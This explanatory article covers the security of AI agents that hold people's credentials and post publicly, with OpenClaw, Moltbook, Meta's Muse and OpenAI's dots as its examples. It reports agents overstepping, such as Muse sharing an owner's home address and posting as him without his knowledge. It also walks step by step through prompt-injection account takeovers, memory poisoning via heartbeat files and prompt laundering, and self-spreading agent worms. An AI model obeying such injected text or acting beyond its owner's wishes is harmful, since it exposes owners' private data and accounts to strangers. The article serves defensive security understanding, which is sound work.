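# Security risks of AI agents that hold a person's credentials and post publicly for them

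## What does an agent with a person's accounts hold and do?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can read, decide and act without a human command for each step. During 2026, such agents moved from hobbyists' computers into mass-market apps. People began to give agents access to their email, calendars, files, shopping and social accounts, and to let them write to strangers and post in public. An agent's owner is the person whose accounts it uses and for whom it acts. The security problem comes as much from what the agent reads as from what it can access, because an agent with access to its owner's mailbox also reads posts, messages and files written by strangers, and any of these may contain instructions aimed at the agent.

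### The parts of an agent

An agent uses the same kind of model as a chatbot. As *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) explains, the difference is that software runs the agent's model in a loop. On each turn, the software sends the model a block of text called the context window, which is the model's only input at that moment. It normally starts with a system prompt, the standing instructions about what the agent is for and how it should behave. The model returns either a reply or a request to use a tool, which is a function such as reading a file, searching the web, running a command or sending an email. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the text and sends it all back to the model.

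OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, is a convenient example because most of its parts are plain text files. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide from Bau Lab, a Northeastern University research group that runs several of these agents, describes each file. SOUL.md holds the agent's personality and values, AGENTS.md its operating rules, and MEMORY.md its long-term knowledge, while a folder of dated notes records what happened each day. A model retains nothing between sessions, so the agent writes to MEMORY.md and the daily notes and later reads them back as part of its context. The agent can edit all of these files, including the ones that define its character.

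Some of these notes later serve as instructions to the agent. OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template*, the standard set of operating rules, directs the agent to record the owner's preferences as commands that begin with "Always", "Never" or "Prefer". It also forbids a few actions, such as sharing private data with people or services the owner did not ask for. These rules are sentences in a prompt. A model will usually follow them, but they do not restrict its tools the way a file permission or a missing password would.

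Agents learn new tasks by installing skills. In *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, the programmer Simon Willison (simonw, 2026) described an OpenClaw skill as a zip file of written instructions with optional scripts. Users were already sharing thousands of them on a public site, ClawHub. An agent may also add abilities without a ready-made skill. When the Bau Lab agents needed email, they installed and configured software to connect to a Proton Mail account and started sending, though nobody had told them how. One of them, Mira, cold-emailed everyone in the lab before anyone told it to stop. An owner's idea of what the agent can do may therefore go out of date within days.

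The last part is the heartbeat, a timer that wakes the agent to work through a task list without being asked. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* documentation gives a default interval of 30 minutes, or an hour with certain Anthropic logins. The scheduler delivers its prompt as a user message, the same form the owner's requests take. In January 2026 the task list was a file, HEARTBEAT.md, that the agent could edit. The current version keeps the list in the scheduler's notes and by default stays quiet when nothing needs attention. Recurring jobs such as inbox checks are set up separately.

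### Ways to hand over an account

An agent needs credentials to act for its owner. A credential is anything a service accepts as proof that a request comes from the account holder. The service checks only the credential, so requests from the owner, the agent, and a thief who has copied the credential all look the same. How much the holder can do depends heavily on the type of credential.

A password is the broadest credential. Unless the service also requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, anyone who has the password can sign in as the owner and do nearly everything the owner can, often including changing the password and locking the owner out. The owner can revoke it only by changing it everywhere it is used. Hosted agents do work with passwords. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), for example, promised support for the password manager 1Password so that the company's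 agent could use a person's existing logins from storage that the model cannot read.

An agent can also use an account without the password, through a browser in which the owner has already signed in. After a login, a website leaves a session cookie in the browser and treats whoever presents that cookie as the account holder. OpenClaw's *Browser control risks* warns that a model with such a browser can reach every account that is open in it. Few people could list all of those accounts from memory. If webmail is among them, the agent can also get into other accounts, because many services send password-reset links by email. *Browser control risks* recommends a separate browser profile for the agent, but OpenClaw also offers two ways to control the owner's own signed-in Chrome. According to its documentation, one requires someone at the computer to approve the connection, and the other uses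 a browser extension and works with nobody at the computer.

API keys are long strings that services issue for programs to use. Many give broad rights over an account and stay valid until someone deletes them, and anyone who finds one can use it. Willison's simonw newsletter describes an OpenClaw agent that received a voice message it could not play. It converted the audio to another format, found an OpenAI API key and used it to get a transcript. The agent put the key to this new use on its own initiative, and an attacker in control of the agent could do the same.

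The narrowest common arrangement is an access token, a revocable credential that a service issues to one program for a list of permitted actions, called scopes. The owner signs in at the service itself and approves the list, so the program never handles the password. Meta lets the owners of its agent decide whether it may only read their mail or also send it. A read-only token lets its holder copy messages but not answer them, and the owner can cancel the token without affecting anything else. Cancelling it does not recover data already copied, and Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto, whom Sataua interviewed, said there was "no taking back" data that an agent had already seen.

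### OpenClaw, Moltbook, Muse and dots

OpenClaw, which Peter Steinberger built and first released as Clawdbot and then as Moltbot, runs on a computer its owner controls. A component called the gateway connects the model to messaging apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Discord, so the owner can give orders by text message. *Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw*, an analysis by the security company Irregular, lists what the agent's tools can reach on that computer: the file system, the command line and connections to outside services. Some owners bought a separate Mac Mini for the agent to keep it from damaging their main computer. Willison pointed out in the simonw newsletter that they then connected it to their private email anyway. The separate machine protects the files on the main computer but not the accounts connected to the agent.

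Moltbook is a social network for agents, modelled on sites like Facebook and Reddit, that opened on 28 January 2026. Signing up works as follows:

1. The owner sends the agent a link to a skill file on Moltbook's website.
2. The agent reads the file, downloads some further files and registers an account, for which it receives an API key.
3. The owner claims the agent with a public post on X.
4. The agent adds an entry to its heartbeat list: if at least four hours have passed since the last visit, fetch a file of instructions from Moltbook and follow it.

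From then on, the agent returns to the site by itself to browse, post, comment and vote. Its owner has to trust whoever runs the site, as Willison noticed at once, and a fault in Moltbook's database exposed agents' keys within the first week. The owner also has to trust everyone who posts there. Irregular called the feed an "unauthenticated control plane", meaning a channel for steering the agents that does not check who is using it.

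Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026, bringing the same idea to people who would never install OpenClaw. Khaleej Times' *Meta launches AI agent 'Muse' that can access other apps* (2026) reported that Meta had modelled it on OpenClaw and that it can access apps for email, calendars, payments, health, shopping and the smart home. Each agent runs on its own virtual machine in Meta's cloud, where a second agent checks its actions, and keeps working after the owner closes the app. According to Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent*, Muse connects to services including Google Workspace, Ticketmaster and Apple Health, and can build its own connection to any service with a public API. It asks before sending an email or buying something, but completes tasks it classes as low-risk without approval.

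OpenAI followed on 29 September with agents called dots. According to *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of OpenAI's launch post, a dot has its own cloud computer, can connect to more than 4,000 apps and works around the clock. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Unveils Always-On 'Dots' Agents, Cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol Model At DevDay 2026* (2026) reported that a dot has read-only access when it does background research, that owners can set rules on which actions it may take alone, and that some sensitive steps, such as changing a password, must always be done by the owner. In a typical errand described in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the dot finds that a television the owner bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the owner approves, starts a refund request.

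An OpenClaw owner is also the system administrator and has to choose the browser profile, the tools and the limits. Meta and OpenAI make most of those choices for their customers. That probably prevents many mistakes, but a single flaw in a provider's design can affect all of its customers.

### Whose name is on the post

An agent can write from its owner's account or from its own account that points back to the owner. Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, used the first arrangement when he let the agent Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Sataua reported that, without Robb's knowledge, Muse agreed to a pickup, gave the buyer Robb's home address and, when the buyer turned up late at night, sent "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Nobody had attacked the agent, and the buyer had good reason to think he was dealing with Robb.

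On Moltbook, an agent has its own name and profile. Its key controls only its Moltbook account, so someone who steals the key cannot use it to post as the owner on X. But readers can see whose agent it is. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports links to an X account (which the paper calls Twitter) for 17,745 of the 20,894 agents that had posted by 2 February, or 84.9%.

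The same agent may speak both as itself and for its owner. OpenClaw's template has the agent speak as itself in group chats, but send or post on the owner's behalf when the owner asks. According to OpenClaw's *Security* page, an agent with the messaging tool can by default send messages across different conversations and messaging services, so what it reads in one place can affect what it writes in another under a different name.

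### How many people use them

The available figures measure interest better than use. OpenClaw had more than 114,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub by 30 January 2026, about two months after its release, but a star is a bookmark, and developers who star a project may not install it. Moltbook displayed roughly 1.6 million registered agents on 2 February, but Luo and colleagues could find posts by only 20,894 of them, about 1.3%.

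The best figure for Muse is an estimate of about 2.8 million downloads in its first two weeks, from the market-research firm Sensor Tower. It appears in a Reuters report published by The Straits Times, *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports*. The estimate doesn't show how many of those people connected a mailbox. OpenAI's figure of 1.2 billion weekly users covers all of ChatGPT, not just dots. Since 2 December, dots have been available worldwide on the Plus plan, as well as on Pro and business plans, so many people could switch one on, but it is unclear how many have.

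### Prompt injection, the confused deputy and the lethal trifecta

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow the instructions of the text's author instead of the owner's. It is indirect when the text is in content the agent reads while working, such as a web page, an email or a comment. The attacker then only needs to write somewhere the agent will read, without contacting the owner or having access to the owner's machine.

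In computer security, "confused deputy" is an older term for a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority tricks into using it for them. In the textbook case, a compiler on a shared computer had permission to write to the system's billing file, but its users did not. One user gave the billing file's name as the place to save some output, and the compiler overwrote the bills. An agent under injection is in much the same position, since the mailbox accepts its requests because they come from the program that the owner authorised. Irregular uses the phrase "hijacked deputy" for the OpenClaw case.

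Whether an injection can do serious harm depends on what the agent can access and do. Willison's lethal trifecta is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. With all three, an attacker can plant an instruction that makes the agent fetch private data and send it to them. If any one is missing, this kind of theft fails. Irregular widened the scheme to cover harms other than stolen data. Its version combines authority (access to privileged systems, sensitive resources or powers tied to the owner's identity), exposure (reading text that an attacker can influence) and action (the ability to cause effects in the outside world, including irreversible ones). The wider version is more useful for agents that hold accounts because it covers cases such as an agent deleting its owner's files on a stranger's instruction, which Willison's definition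 excludes because no data is sent out.

Suppose an owner connects an agent to email and signs it up to Moltbook. Every few hours the agent runs and reads posts that anyone's agent may have written, which exposes it to untrusted content. The mailbox gives it private data and authority, and posting gives it a way to send that data out. Because its posts are public, an attacker whose post gets the agent to quote the owner's mail can read the reply on the site. Restricting the agent to read-only mail would not prevent this, because the data leaves through Moltbook. An agent that can both read and send email has the untrusted content, the private data and the way out through email alone, since anyone who knows the address can write to it.

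## How does a stranger's text become an instruction?

An AI model receives a stranger's email and its owner's orders in the same form, as text in the context window. Suppose the owner asks an agent to summarise the morning's mail. The software fetches the messages and adds them below the request, and the model works out what to do next from the system prompt, the request and the mail together. If one message asks the reader to forward the latest invoice to a new address, the model may return a tool call that forwards it. The software carries out the call with the owner's credential because it has no record of which sentence led to the call.

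The model has wrongly inferred who is asking for what, without anyone stealing a password or breaking into a computer. Agents need to make such inferences to be useful. For example, an owner who tells an agent to do what a colleague asks in her latest email wants it to take instructions from that email. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that a workable rule would have to find the instructions inside the data and then decide which of them the agent should follow.

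### From a hijacked Twitter bot to indirect injection

In September 2022 the data researcher Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, a text model OpenAI released in 2020, would abandon a translation if the text to be translated contained instructions to do so. This happened even when Goodside warned the model that the text might contain tricks. A day later, Willison (2022) named the problem "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He traced it to programmers joining their own instructions and a user's text into one string. Goodside then tried putting the user's text in quotation marks, but another user got around this with text that appeared to close the quotation and begin a new task.

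The first public attack on a working bot came the same week. Remoteli.io, a remote jobs site, ran a GPT-3 bot on Twitter that replied cheerfully to tweets about remote work. According to Ars Technica's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered “prompt injection” hack* (2022), hundreds of people tried to get it to ignore its directions and say something else, and the bot soon shut down. By then it had posted that Senator Ted Cruz was the Zodiac Killer, in an exchange that Willison recorded, and that it would overthrow the president if he did not support remote work. It had also revealed its instructions to one user. The bot could only post from one account, so the damage was mostly embarrassment.

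The pranksters had to address the bot themselves. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced an indirect form of the attack that removed this need. They built a mock assistant on GPT-4 that could search, open web pages, read and send email, and look up contacts. They prepared all its content, and it could not reach real systems. One planted email contained instructions that made the assistant look up its owner's contacts and forward the same instructions to them.

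The researchers also attacked a real product, Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the Edge browser. They put their text in an HTML comment, which browsers do not display. Bing Chat then tried to get the user's real name through small talk about work and pen names, and offered a link with the name hidden in it. The planted text included the goal and an instruction not to raise suspicion, but the model came up with the small talk itself. Bing Chat's filter also let through requests from a page that it blocked when a user typed them. These individual demonstrations showed that the attack was possible, but not how reliable it was.

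### Why labels help only partly

Developers now use role markers to show a model whether each part of its context comes from the system prompt, the user, the model itself or a tool, and providers train models to treat tool output as information rather than orders. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* also describes putting boundary markers around outside content, with a note that the source is external. OpenClaw removes strings that some self-hosted models would read as role markers, because an attacker could use them to forge a system message.

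Labels make attacks harder, but the model treats a label as one clue among several. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much labels matter. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on identical web text with different role labels, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the label. They then labeled real user messages as tool output, which is how an injection reaches an agent. Inside four open-weight models, text that sounded like a user still counted as the user's almost regardless of its label. The probes gave it a 76–88% probability of being the user's and never more than 20% of being a tool's.

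The same measurement predicted which attacks worked. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to send out a private file while it summarised a web page, changing only the framing around the command. The attack succeeded in 2% of attempts where the probe gave the command the lowest probability of coming from the user, and in 70% where it gave the highest. Even just stating that the user had written the text raised that probability. The models they probed have between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and larger commercial models may be better at telling roles apart.

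Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that no training can make the separation perfect while models are built as they are now. A model turns each token, a word or part of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the list is the same whoever wrote the token. To know which text to trust, the model has to recover the source from such numbers. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, even the best possible guesser is wrong with probability

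½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text produce identical patterns of numbers and 1 if the patterns never overlap. At a distance of 0.9, the guesser is wrong 5% of the time. The error disappears only if there is no overlap at all.

For raw embeddings, the overlap is certain, because instructions and spam share words such as "you" and "should". But a model's decisions depend on deeper representations that also reflect position and context, and Pant and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that these overlap too. The probe results make the assumption plausible for the models tested. The argument concerns guarantees, so it cannot be used to predict how often attacks will succeed, and it does not apply where a program outside the model decides which actions to allow.

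*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that when a model only tends statistically to separate instructions from data, an attacker can run an optimisation program to search for the exceptions. Researchers are still working on better delimiters. *LTBD* (2026) replaces written delimiters with four learned ones and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Learned delimiters are probably harder to forge than written ones, but the model must still give them more weight than the style of the text between them.

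### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack that web developers know how to stop. SQL is the language programs use to give commands to databases. If a website pastes a visitor's username straight into a command, a visitor can type a command in the username box and the database will run it. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the command with a placeholder for the username and sends the username separately, so the database never runs the username as a command.

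Willison hoped in 2022 that models could have one slot for instructions and another for data. One OpenAI model already had both slots, and injections in the data slot still worked. By April 2023 he thought separating instructions from data would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, given how language models are built.

A language model has no equivalent of a database's formal grammar, which settles what is a command and what is a value before anything runs. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explained that a model only predicts the next token from the text so far. He called it an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its privileges, but he thinks they can only make attacks on a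 language model rarer and less harmful. He also warned against filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

Separating instructions from data would not stop every attack. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that false data can mislead an agent even if it obeys no outside instructions. For example, if a fraudster changes the account number on an invoice and the owner asks the agent to pay it, the agent can follow the owner's order exactly and still pay the wrong person.

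### From a comment to an unwanted post

A potter might ask her agent to summarise the comments on pictures of her new work on a social network. The agent can also read her calendar and post from her account. One of the comments, from an account she does not know, could be written like a note from her to her assistant, asking for a public reply that lists the days this month when she will be away from home.

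| What happens | How the model treats it | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The software fetches the comments and adds them to the context. | Material for the summary | Giving the agent no calendar access for this job |
| The model reads the planted comment. | Another request from the owner | A label marking the comment as outside text, though this only lowers the odds |
| The model asks to search the calendar. | A step in the owner's task | A separate check that compares the action with her original request |
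| The model asks to post a reply with the dates. | The answer she wanted | Her approval of the exact text and where it will appear |
| The site accepts the credential and publishes the reply. | A finished task | An access token that does not permit posting |

The checks in the first and last rows are the most dependable because they work however the model interprets the comment. The check on the calendar search works only because her request was narrow and summarising comments doesn't require a calendar. If she had told the agent to deal with the comments, it could have had a good reason to search the calendar, for instance if a customer had asked when the studio was open. Her approval works as a check if she reads the reply before agreeing to it. She can delete the reply once it is public, but the person who planted the comment may already have the dates.

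Researchers have produced the same result with real products on GitHub, where programmers propose and discuss changes to code. Techzine reported that Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, which reads proposed changes automatically, published its own keys in a comment when a researcher, Guan, put instructions in the title of a proposal. Anthropic rated the flaw's severity 9.4, in the critical range. Google's Gemini CLI Action posted its API key publicly after a similar attack. Microsoft (2026) has also seen injection attempts in public code repositories, including some in HTML comments that readers of the page would not see.

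### The Reddit comment and the one-time code

In July 2025 staff at Brave, a browser company developing an AI assistant of its own, used a Reddit comment to take over an account through a rival's product. The product was Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity with an assistant that can read pages and operate the sites where its user is logged in. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, describe the demonstration. The user opened a Reddit thread and clicked a button to summarise the page. One comment contained instructions behind a spoiler cover, which hides text until a reader clicks on it. Comet passed part of the page to its model without separating it from the user's request, and the assistant did the following:

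1. It opened the user's Perplexity account page and read the email address there.
2. It began a new login with that address, so Perplexity emailed a one-time code. The instructions used a variant of the site's address where the existing login did not count.
3. It opened Gmail, where the user was already logged in, and read the code.
4. It replied to the Reddit comment with the email address and the code.

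Anyone reading the thread could now log in to the user's Perplexity account. The user had done nothing after the first click. Browsers normally stop one website from reading another, but that protection was useless here because the assistant visited each site as the user.

Brave reported the flaw on 25 July and Perplexity issued a fix two days later. A retest the next day showed the fix was incomplete. On 13 August the flaw appeared to be closed, and Brave published its account a week later. After publication, Brave added that further tests had shown Perplexity was still not fully protected against this kind of attack. According to PPC Land, Perplexity's head of communications said the vulnerability was fixed. Both statements could be true if Perplexity had blocked the route used in the demonstration but left others open. Two months later Brave found that Comet would also follow instructions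 in a screenshot that were too faint for a person to see. In a passage Willison quoted, Brave called indirect injection "a systemic challenge" for AI browsers.

Perplexity knew about the general problem before it launched Comet. In April 2025 it hired the security firm Trail of Bits, whose testers wrote several web pages that made the assistant send the user's Gmail messages to an attacker's server. Some of the planted text imitated the user, and some imitated a system message or a security check. According to Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026), one fake warning worked only because it contained accidental spelling mistakes. Once the testers corrected the spelling, the assistant recognised the warning as fake. Perplexity's security lead said the audit had helped the company close these gaps before launch, but Brave still gained access to a user's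 mail three months later.

Brave first recommended that browsers clearly separate the user's instructions from the page when sending them to the model. Willison (2025) replied in *Agentic Browser Security*, "If only it were that easy!", because both still enter the same stream of tokens. Brave also said that a model's output after reading a page remains potentially unsafe. Its other recommendations rely less on how the model reads the page. Each action should pass an independent check against the user's request, and the user should confirm sensitive actions, such as sending an email. Brave also wanted a separate mode for agents, so that summarising a thread would not give the assistant access to every account open in the browser.

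### The contact with an instruction in its name

Comet's user had opened a stranger's page, but in a test by the security company Imperva, the stranger's text reached the agent inside a message from its owner. The company's *Compromise OpenClaw with Prompt Injections in Message Objects* describes an attacker who sends the owner a contact card with an instruction placed far into a long name. The messaging app shows only the start of the name, so the owner sees nothing odd and passes the card to the agent, perhaps asking it to look up the person's business.

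OpenClaw wrote the name and number into the text of the owner's message, between angle brackets. The attacker put a closing bracket inside the name, so the rest of the name looked like the owner's words. The agent, running on a preview of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, downloaded a script from Imperva's server and ran it. The script only created an empty file, but a real attacker could have run any program that the agent had permission to run. Instructions in the label of a shared location worked too.

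An instruction hidden in an image failed. Imperva suggests that models were trained on many attacks through images and few through contact cards. That explanation fits the result, because OpenClaw put neither images nor contact cards inside the markers it uses for web pages, so the markers can't account for the difference. But images and contact cards differ in other ways too, and a few demonstrations on one model aren't enough to establish which difference mattered.

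OpenClaw released a fix in version 2026.4.23, before the findings became public. The Hacker News (2026) reported them in June. According to OpenClaw's release notes, the software now puts text from contacts and locations in a separate block marked as untrusted, "limiting" hidden instructions. The same release did this for the names of groups and their members. The stray bracket was a flaw like SQL injection, and moving the text to a structured block is the right fix for it. But the name still enters the context, and the model has to treat it as untrusted. Imperva saw similar handling of contacts in other assistants and noted that there is no common standard for how messaging apps pass such items to a model.

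An owner is therefore still exposed even if nobody else can message the agent. OpenClaw's own guidance includes this warning and lists web pages, emails, attachments and pasted text among the things that can carry an attack.

### When the writer is another agent

An agent on Moltbook is there to read strangers' text and answer it, which weakens the check that would have protected the potter. A calendar search looks wrong when the owner has asked for a summary of comments. But an owner who signs an agent up to Moltbook has in effect told it to read what others write and join in, so if another agent asks what the owner is working on this week, answering fits the task. Irregular adds that OpenClaw treats whatever its model decides as the owner's intent. Visits also run on a timer, so the owner is usually not there to notice a strange reply.

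An attacker can also use an agent to produce thousands of comments instead of writing each one by hand. The agent can word each comment differently, so a model is less likely to recognise them from training. The attacker can then read the replies on the site and adjust the next attempt. Nearly 21,000 agents had posted on Moltbook by early February. If each of them read an injection once, and it worked on only one agent in a thousand, it would still work on about 20.

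An attacker can also get one agent to write the instruction that another obeys. On 4 May 2026 someone used X to move 3 billion DRB tokens out of a cryptocurrency wallet assigned to Grok, X's chatbot. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts their value at $150,000 to $200,000. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the likely sequence from posts on X. The attacker sent Grok a message in Morse code, and Grok decoded it in a public reply. The decoded text was an order to Bankrbot, an agent that carries out cryptocurrency transactions, which then made the transfer. Decoding the message was harmless on its own, but Bankrbot received a plainly worded order from the account that the wallet belonged to, so a check on the sender's identity would not have stopped it.

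## How does an injected instruction persist and spread?

A planted comment normally stops working when the agent starts a new session, unless the agent has copied it into its notes. Planting text in an agent's memory so that it affects later sessions is called memory poisoning. If the agent can also post or send messages, the planted text may include a command to pass the instruction on to other agents.

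### From a passing text to a standing order

Zha and Wang explain in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) that a stored attack needs three steps in order. The agent writes the attacker's text into a file it keeps, a later session loads that file into the context, and the agent acts on the text with whatever permissions it has. File permissions are little help, because an agent with a memory must be able to write notes and read them back. A hostile line in a file also does nothing until a model reads it, so Zha and Wang consider reading more dangerous than writing, although worries about tampering usually focus on writing.

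Whether an agent obeys a planted instruction also depends on where the file enters the context. Zha and Wang examined three open-source agent programs, which they left unnamed while the makers worked on fixes, and found 31 files or records that could carry an instruction from one session to the next. The programs loaded 26 of them as part of a user message and five as part of the system prompt. The test agents obeyed planted text more often when it was in a user message, though Zha and Wang gave no rates. Heartbeat lists are loaded in user messages, which puts them in the more dangerous group.

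*Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* (McCauley, Schulz and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at the security company HiddenLayer took over an OpenClaw agent in February 2026. A user asked the agent to summarise a web page, and instructions in the page made it download and run a script that added lines to its heartbeat file, HEARTBEAT.md. OpenClaw didn't ask the user to approve any of this. From then on, the agent checked the researchers' server for new tasks every 30 minutes and carried them out. For one task, it sent the researchers the API keys and tokens that OpenClaw kept unencrypted in a settings file.

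OpenClaw copied HEARTBEAT.md into the system prompt of every new session, so starting a new chat would not have helped the user. The researchers could also change the agent's instructions at any time by editing a page on their own server. The heartbeat file let them keep control with a few lines of ordinary English, but they could have done damage without it, since anyone who can run a script on the computer can already do most things there.

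A Moltbook post might get into the file without any script. Irregular points out that an agent can copy a suggestion from the feed into its own task list, where short checklist items leave little room for caveats such as the suggestion's source. OpenClaw has since moved the list out of that file, but the same could happen with any list that an agent can edit and later receives as a prompt.

An attacker can also deliver the instruction in pieces. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) adds persistent memory as a fourth risk to Willison's lethal trifecta. Messages that look harmless separately can enter memory on different days and form an instruction only when the agent reads them together. OpenClaw made this easier by storing web text, the owner's commands and skill output in the same way, with no record of the source and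 no expiry date.

### How a blocked attack gets into memory

An agent may recognise a malicious instruction and still save it in its notes without a warning. Patrick Walsh of the security company IronCore Labs saw this in April 2026, when he tried to trick an OpenClaw agent that summarised a test mailbox every hour. The agent ran on GPT-5.4, and his direct attacks failed. In some summaries, the agent warned that the messages looked like coordinated injection attempts. But in its daily notes, it recorded what the emails had asked for and left out the warnings. Walsh calls this prompt laundering in *Pwning OpenClaw and Other Agents with Prompt Laundering*, and he presented the attack at the DEF CON security conference in August.

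The hourly mail job did not load the daily notes, so getting a false statement into them was not enough. Every few days, an optional OpenClaw process called dreaming moves recurring facts from the daily notes into MEMORY.md, which every session loads. Walsh therefore repeated the same false statement by email over several days, and rarely needed more than four emails. In one case, the mail job recorded the attacker's address as one of the owner's directly, without dreaming, after the third email. It wrote this both in MEMORY.md and in a file about the owner that every session also loads.

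After that, Walsh could send orders from the address. The agent changed its mail script to forward new messages to him, and edited its own instructions to leave his emails out of the owner's summaries.

Walsh's first orders failed, and he worked out why by reading the agent's logs, an advantage a real attacker would not have had. An attentive owner might also have become suspicious, because the early summaries mentioned the strange emails. But when Walsh played the owner, he saw that the agent had handled the emails, and he just deleted them. That left the notes in place, and cleaning up the notes later would not have repaired the mail script.

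He predicts that other assistants with automatic memory have the same weakness, but he has tested only OpenClaw. He argues that models in general can learn to spot a suspicious command but can't tell from an email whether an address belongs to their owner.

### Copies by email

An instruction spreads if the agents that obey it also pass it on. Programs that copy themselves from computer to computer are called worms, and the first to spread over the internet was the Morris worm of 1988. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, built a version for AI email assistants and named it Morris II. It relies on a prompt that makes the model repeat the prompt in its output. They write this as

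G(w ‖ x ‖ y) → payload ‖ x

where G is the model, x is the planted prompt, w and y are the text around it, and ‖ means that one text follows another. The payload is whatever harmful content the attacker wants. Because the output contains x again, it can do the same to the next model that reads it.

The test assistant saved incoming mail in a database and looked up related messages when it drafted a reply. An email containing a malicious prompt could stay there until a later message caused the assistant to retrieve it. The reply then carried the prompt and some of the user's private information to the next person. In a second version, a prompt embedded in an image made the assistant forward the email immediately. Cohen and colleagues ran the tests on their own application with their own emails to avoid releasing a worm.

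The researchers later repeated the work with 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant in one configuration. In a chain of 20 assistants, the prompt kept copying itself and delivering its payload almost every time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but success fell to 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Both models date from 2024.

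In 2025 the security company Radware found a way to spread an attack through ChatGPT. *ZombieAgent* describes a hostile email that stays in a Gmail inbox until the inbox's owner asks ChatGPT to do something with Gmail. ChatGPT then reads the email, collects addresses from the inbox and sends them to the attacker's server, which emails the same message to each address. Because the server sends the copies, shutting it down would stop the attack from spreading.

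Radware also used a shared file to plant two rules in ChatGPT's memory. One told it to read a particular email from the attacker and follow its instructions whenever the user sent a message. OpenAI had already prevented ChatGPT from using its memory after a connected service in the same chat, but ChatGPT could still use its memory first and then a connected service. Radware reported the flaws on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed them on 16 December. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* noted that Radware did not explain how OpenAI fixed them.

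### Experiments with groups of agents

Combining memory with messaging lets an attack spread without further work from the attacker. Zha and Wang planted one message, which the test agents stored, read back at the next heartbeat and posted in a shared channel, where other agents picked it up. It reached three agents in a row, even when they ran on different agent programs. An agent without permission to send messages kept the instruction but could not pass it on, while one without permission to write files could pass it on but not keep it. The two models they tested, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, followed the instruction every time, but both are old and small.

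*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test on an unmodified version of OpenClaw from March 2026. In each of 2,250 trials, a compromised agent tried to get another agent to write an instruction into AGENTS.md, act on it after a restart and pass it on. All three steps succeeded in 63% of trials, ranging from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with Minimax-M2.5. The attacking agent had up to three attempts of eight turns each. With DeepSeek-V3.2, success rose from 54% on the first attempt to 78% after the retries. In a separate set of 90 trials, the instruction was still in the file after five restarts in all of them.

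The instruction spread further when agents passed it on unchanged. When they had to write it out themselves, they gradually weakened it, so that an order from a coordinator became a suggestion from a peer. These chains reached an average of three agents out of a possible five. Chains that passed on a hostile skill reached an average of 4.8, because the skill stayed the same at every step. Zhang and colleagues also found that agents could spread the instruction without showing any harm themselves. Blocking shell commands stopped the harmful command from running, but the agents still stored the instruction and passed it on at close to the usual rate.

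People can carry an instruction between agents that have no contact with each other by sharing documents. Imperva warned that a single viral item could compromise many OpenClaw agents because they keep what they read in memory. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested this with simulated groups of people who each had a private OpenClaw agent and shared ordinary documents. The attack began with one poisoned document. An agent that read it stored the attacker's goal and an instruction to send every document it wrote through the attacker's server, which added a fresh copy of the attack. This kept the instruction from fading as it spread and also gave the attacker the documents.

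In groups of 30 agents with three poisoned documents, the attack reached 60–80% of agents running GPT-5.6 Luna and 90–100% of those running DeepSeek-V4-Pro or GPT-OSS-120B. One document kept infecting new agents for 41 of the simulation's time steps and caused 22 of the 30 infections in its run. Clearing an agent's memory would not have ended that outbreak, because the agent could pick up the instruction again from the next infected document it read.

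Finding wording that worked on Luna took 4,002 development runs. The researchers stopped developing an attack on another model, Grok 4.6, after 571 runs because of the cost. By then, the attack was getting past the first agent in about a fifth of trials. So stronger models make an attack more expensive to develop, but an attacker who finds one that works can reuse it on every agent with the same model.

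### When does an instruction spread by itself?

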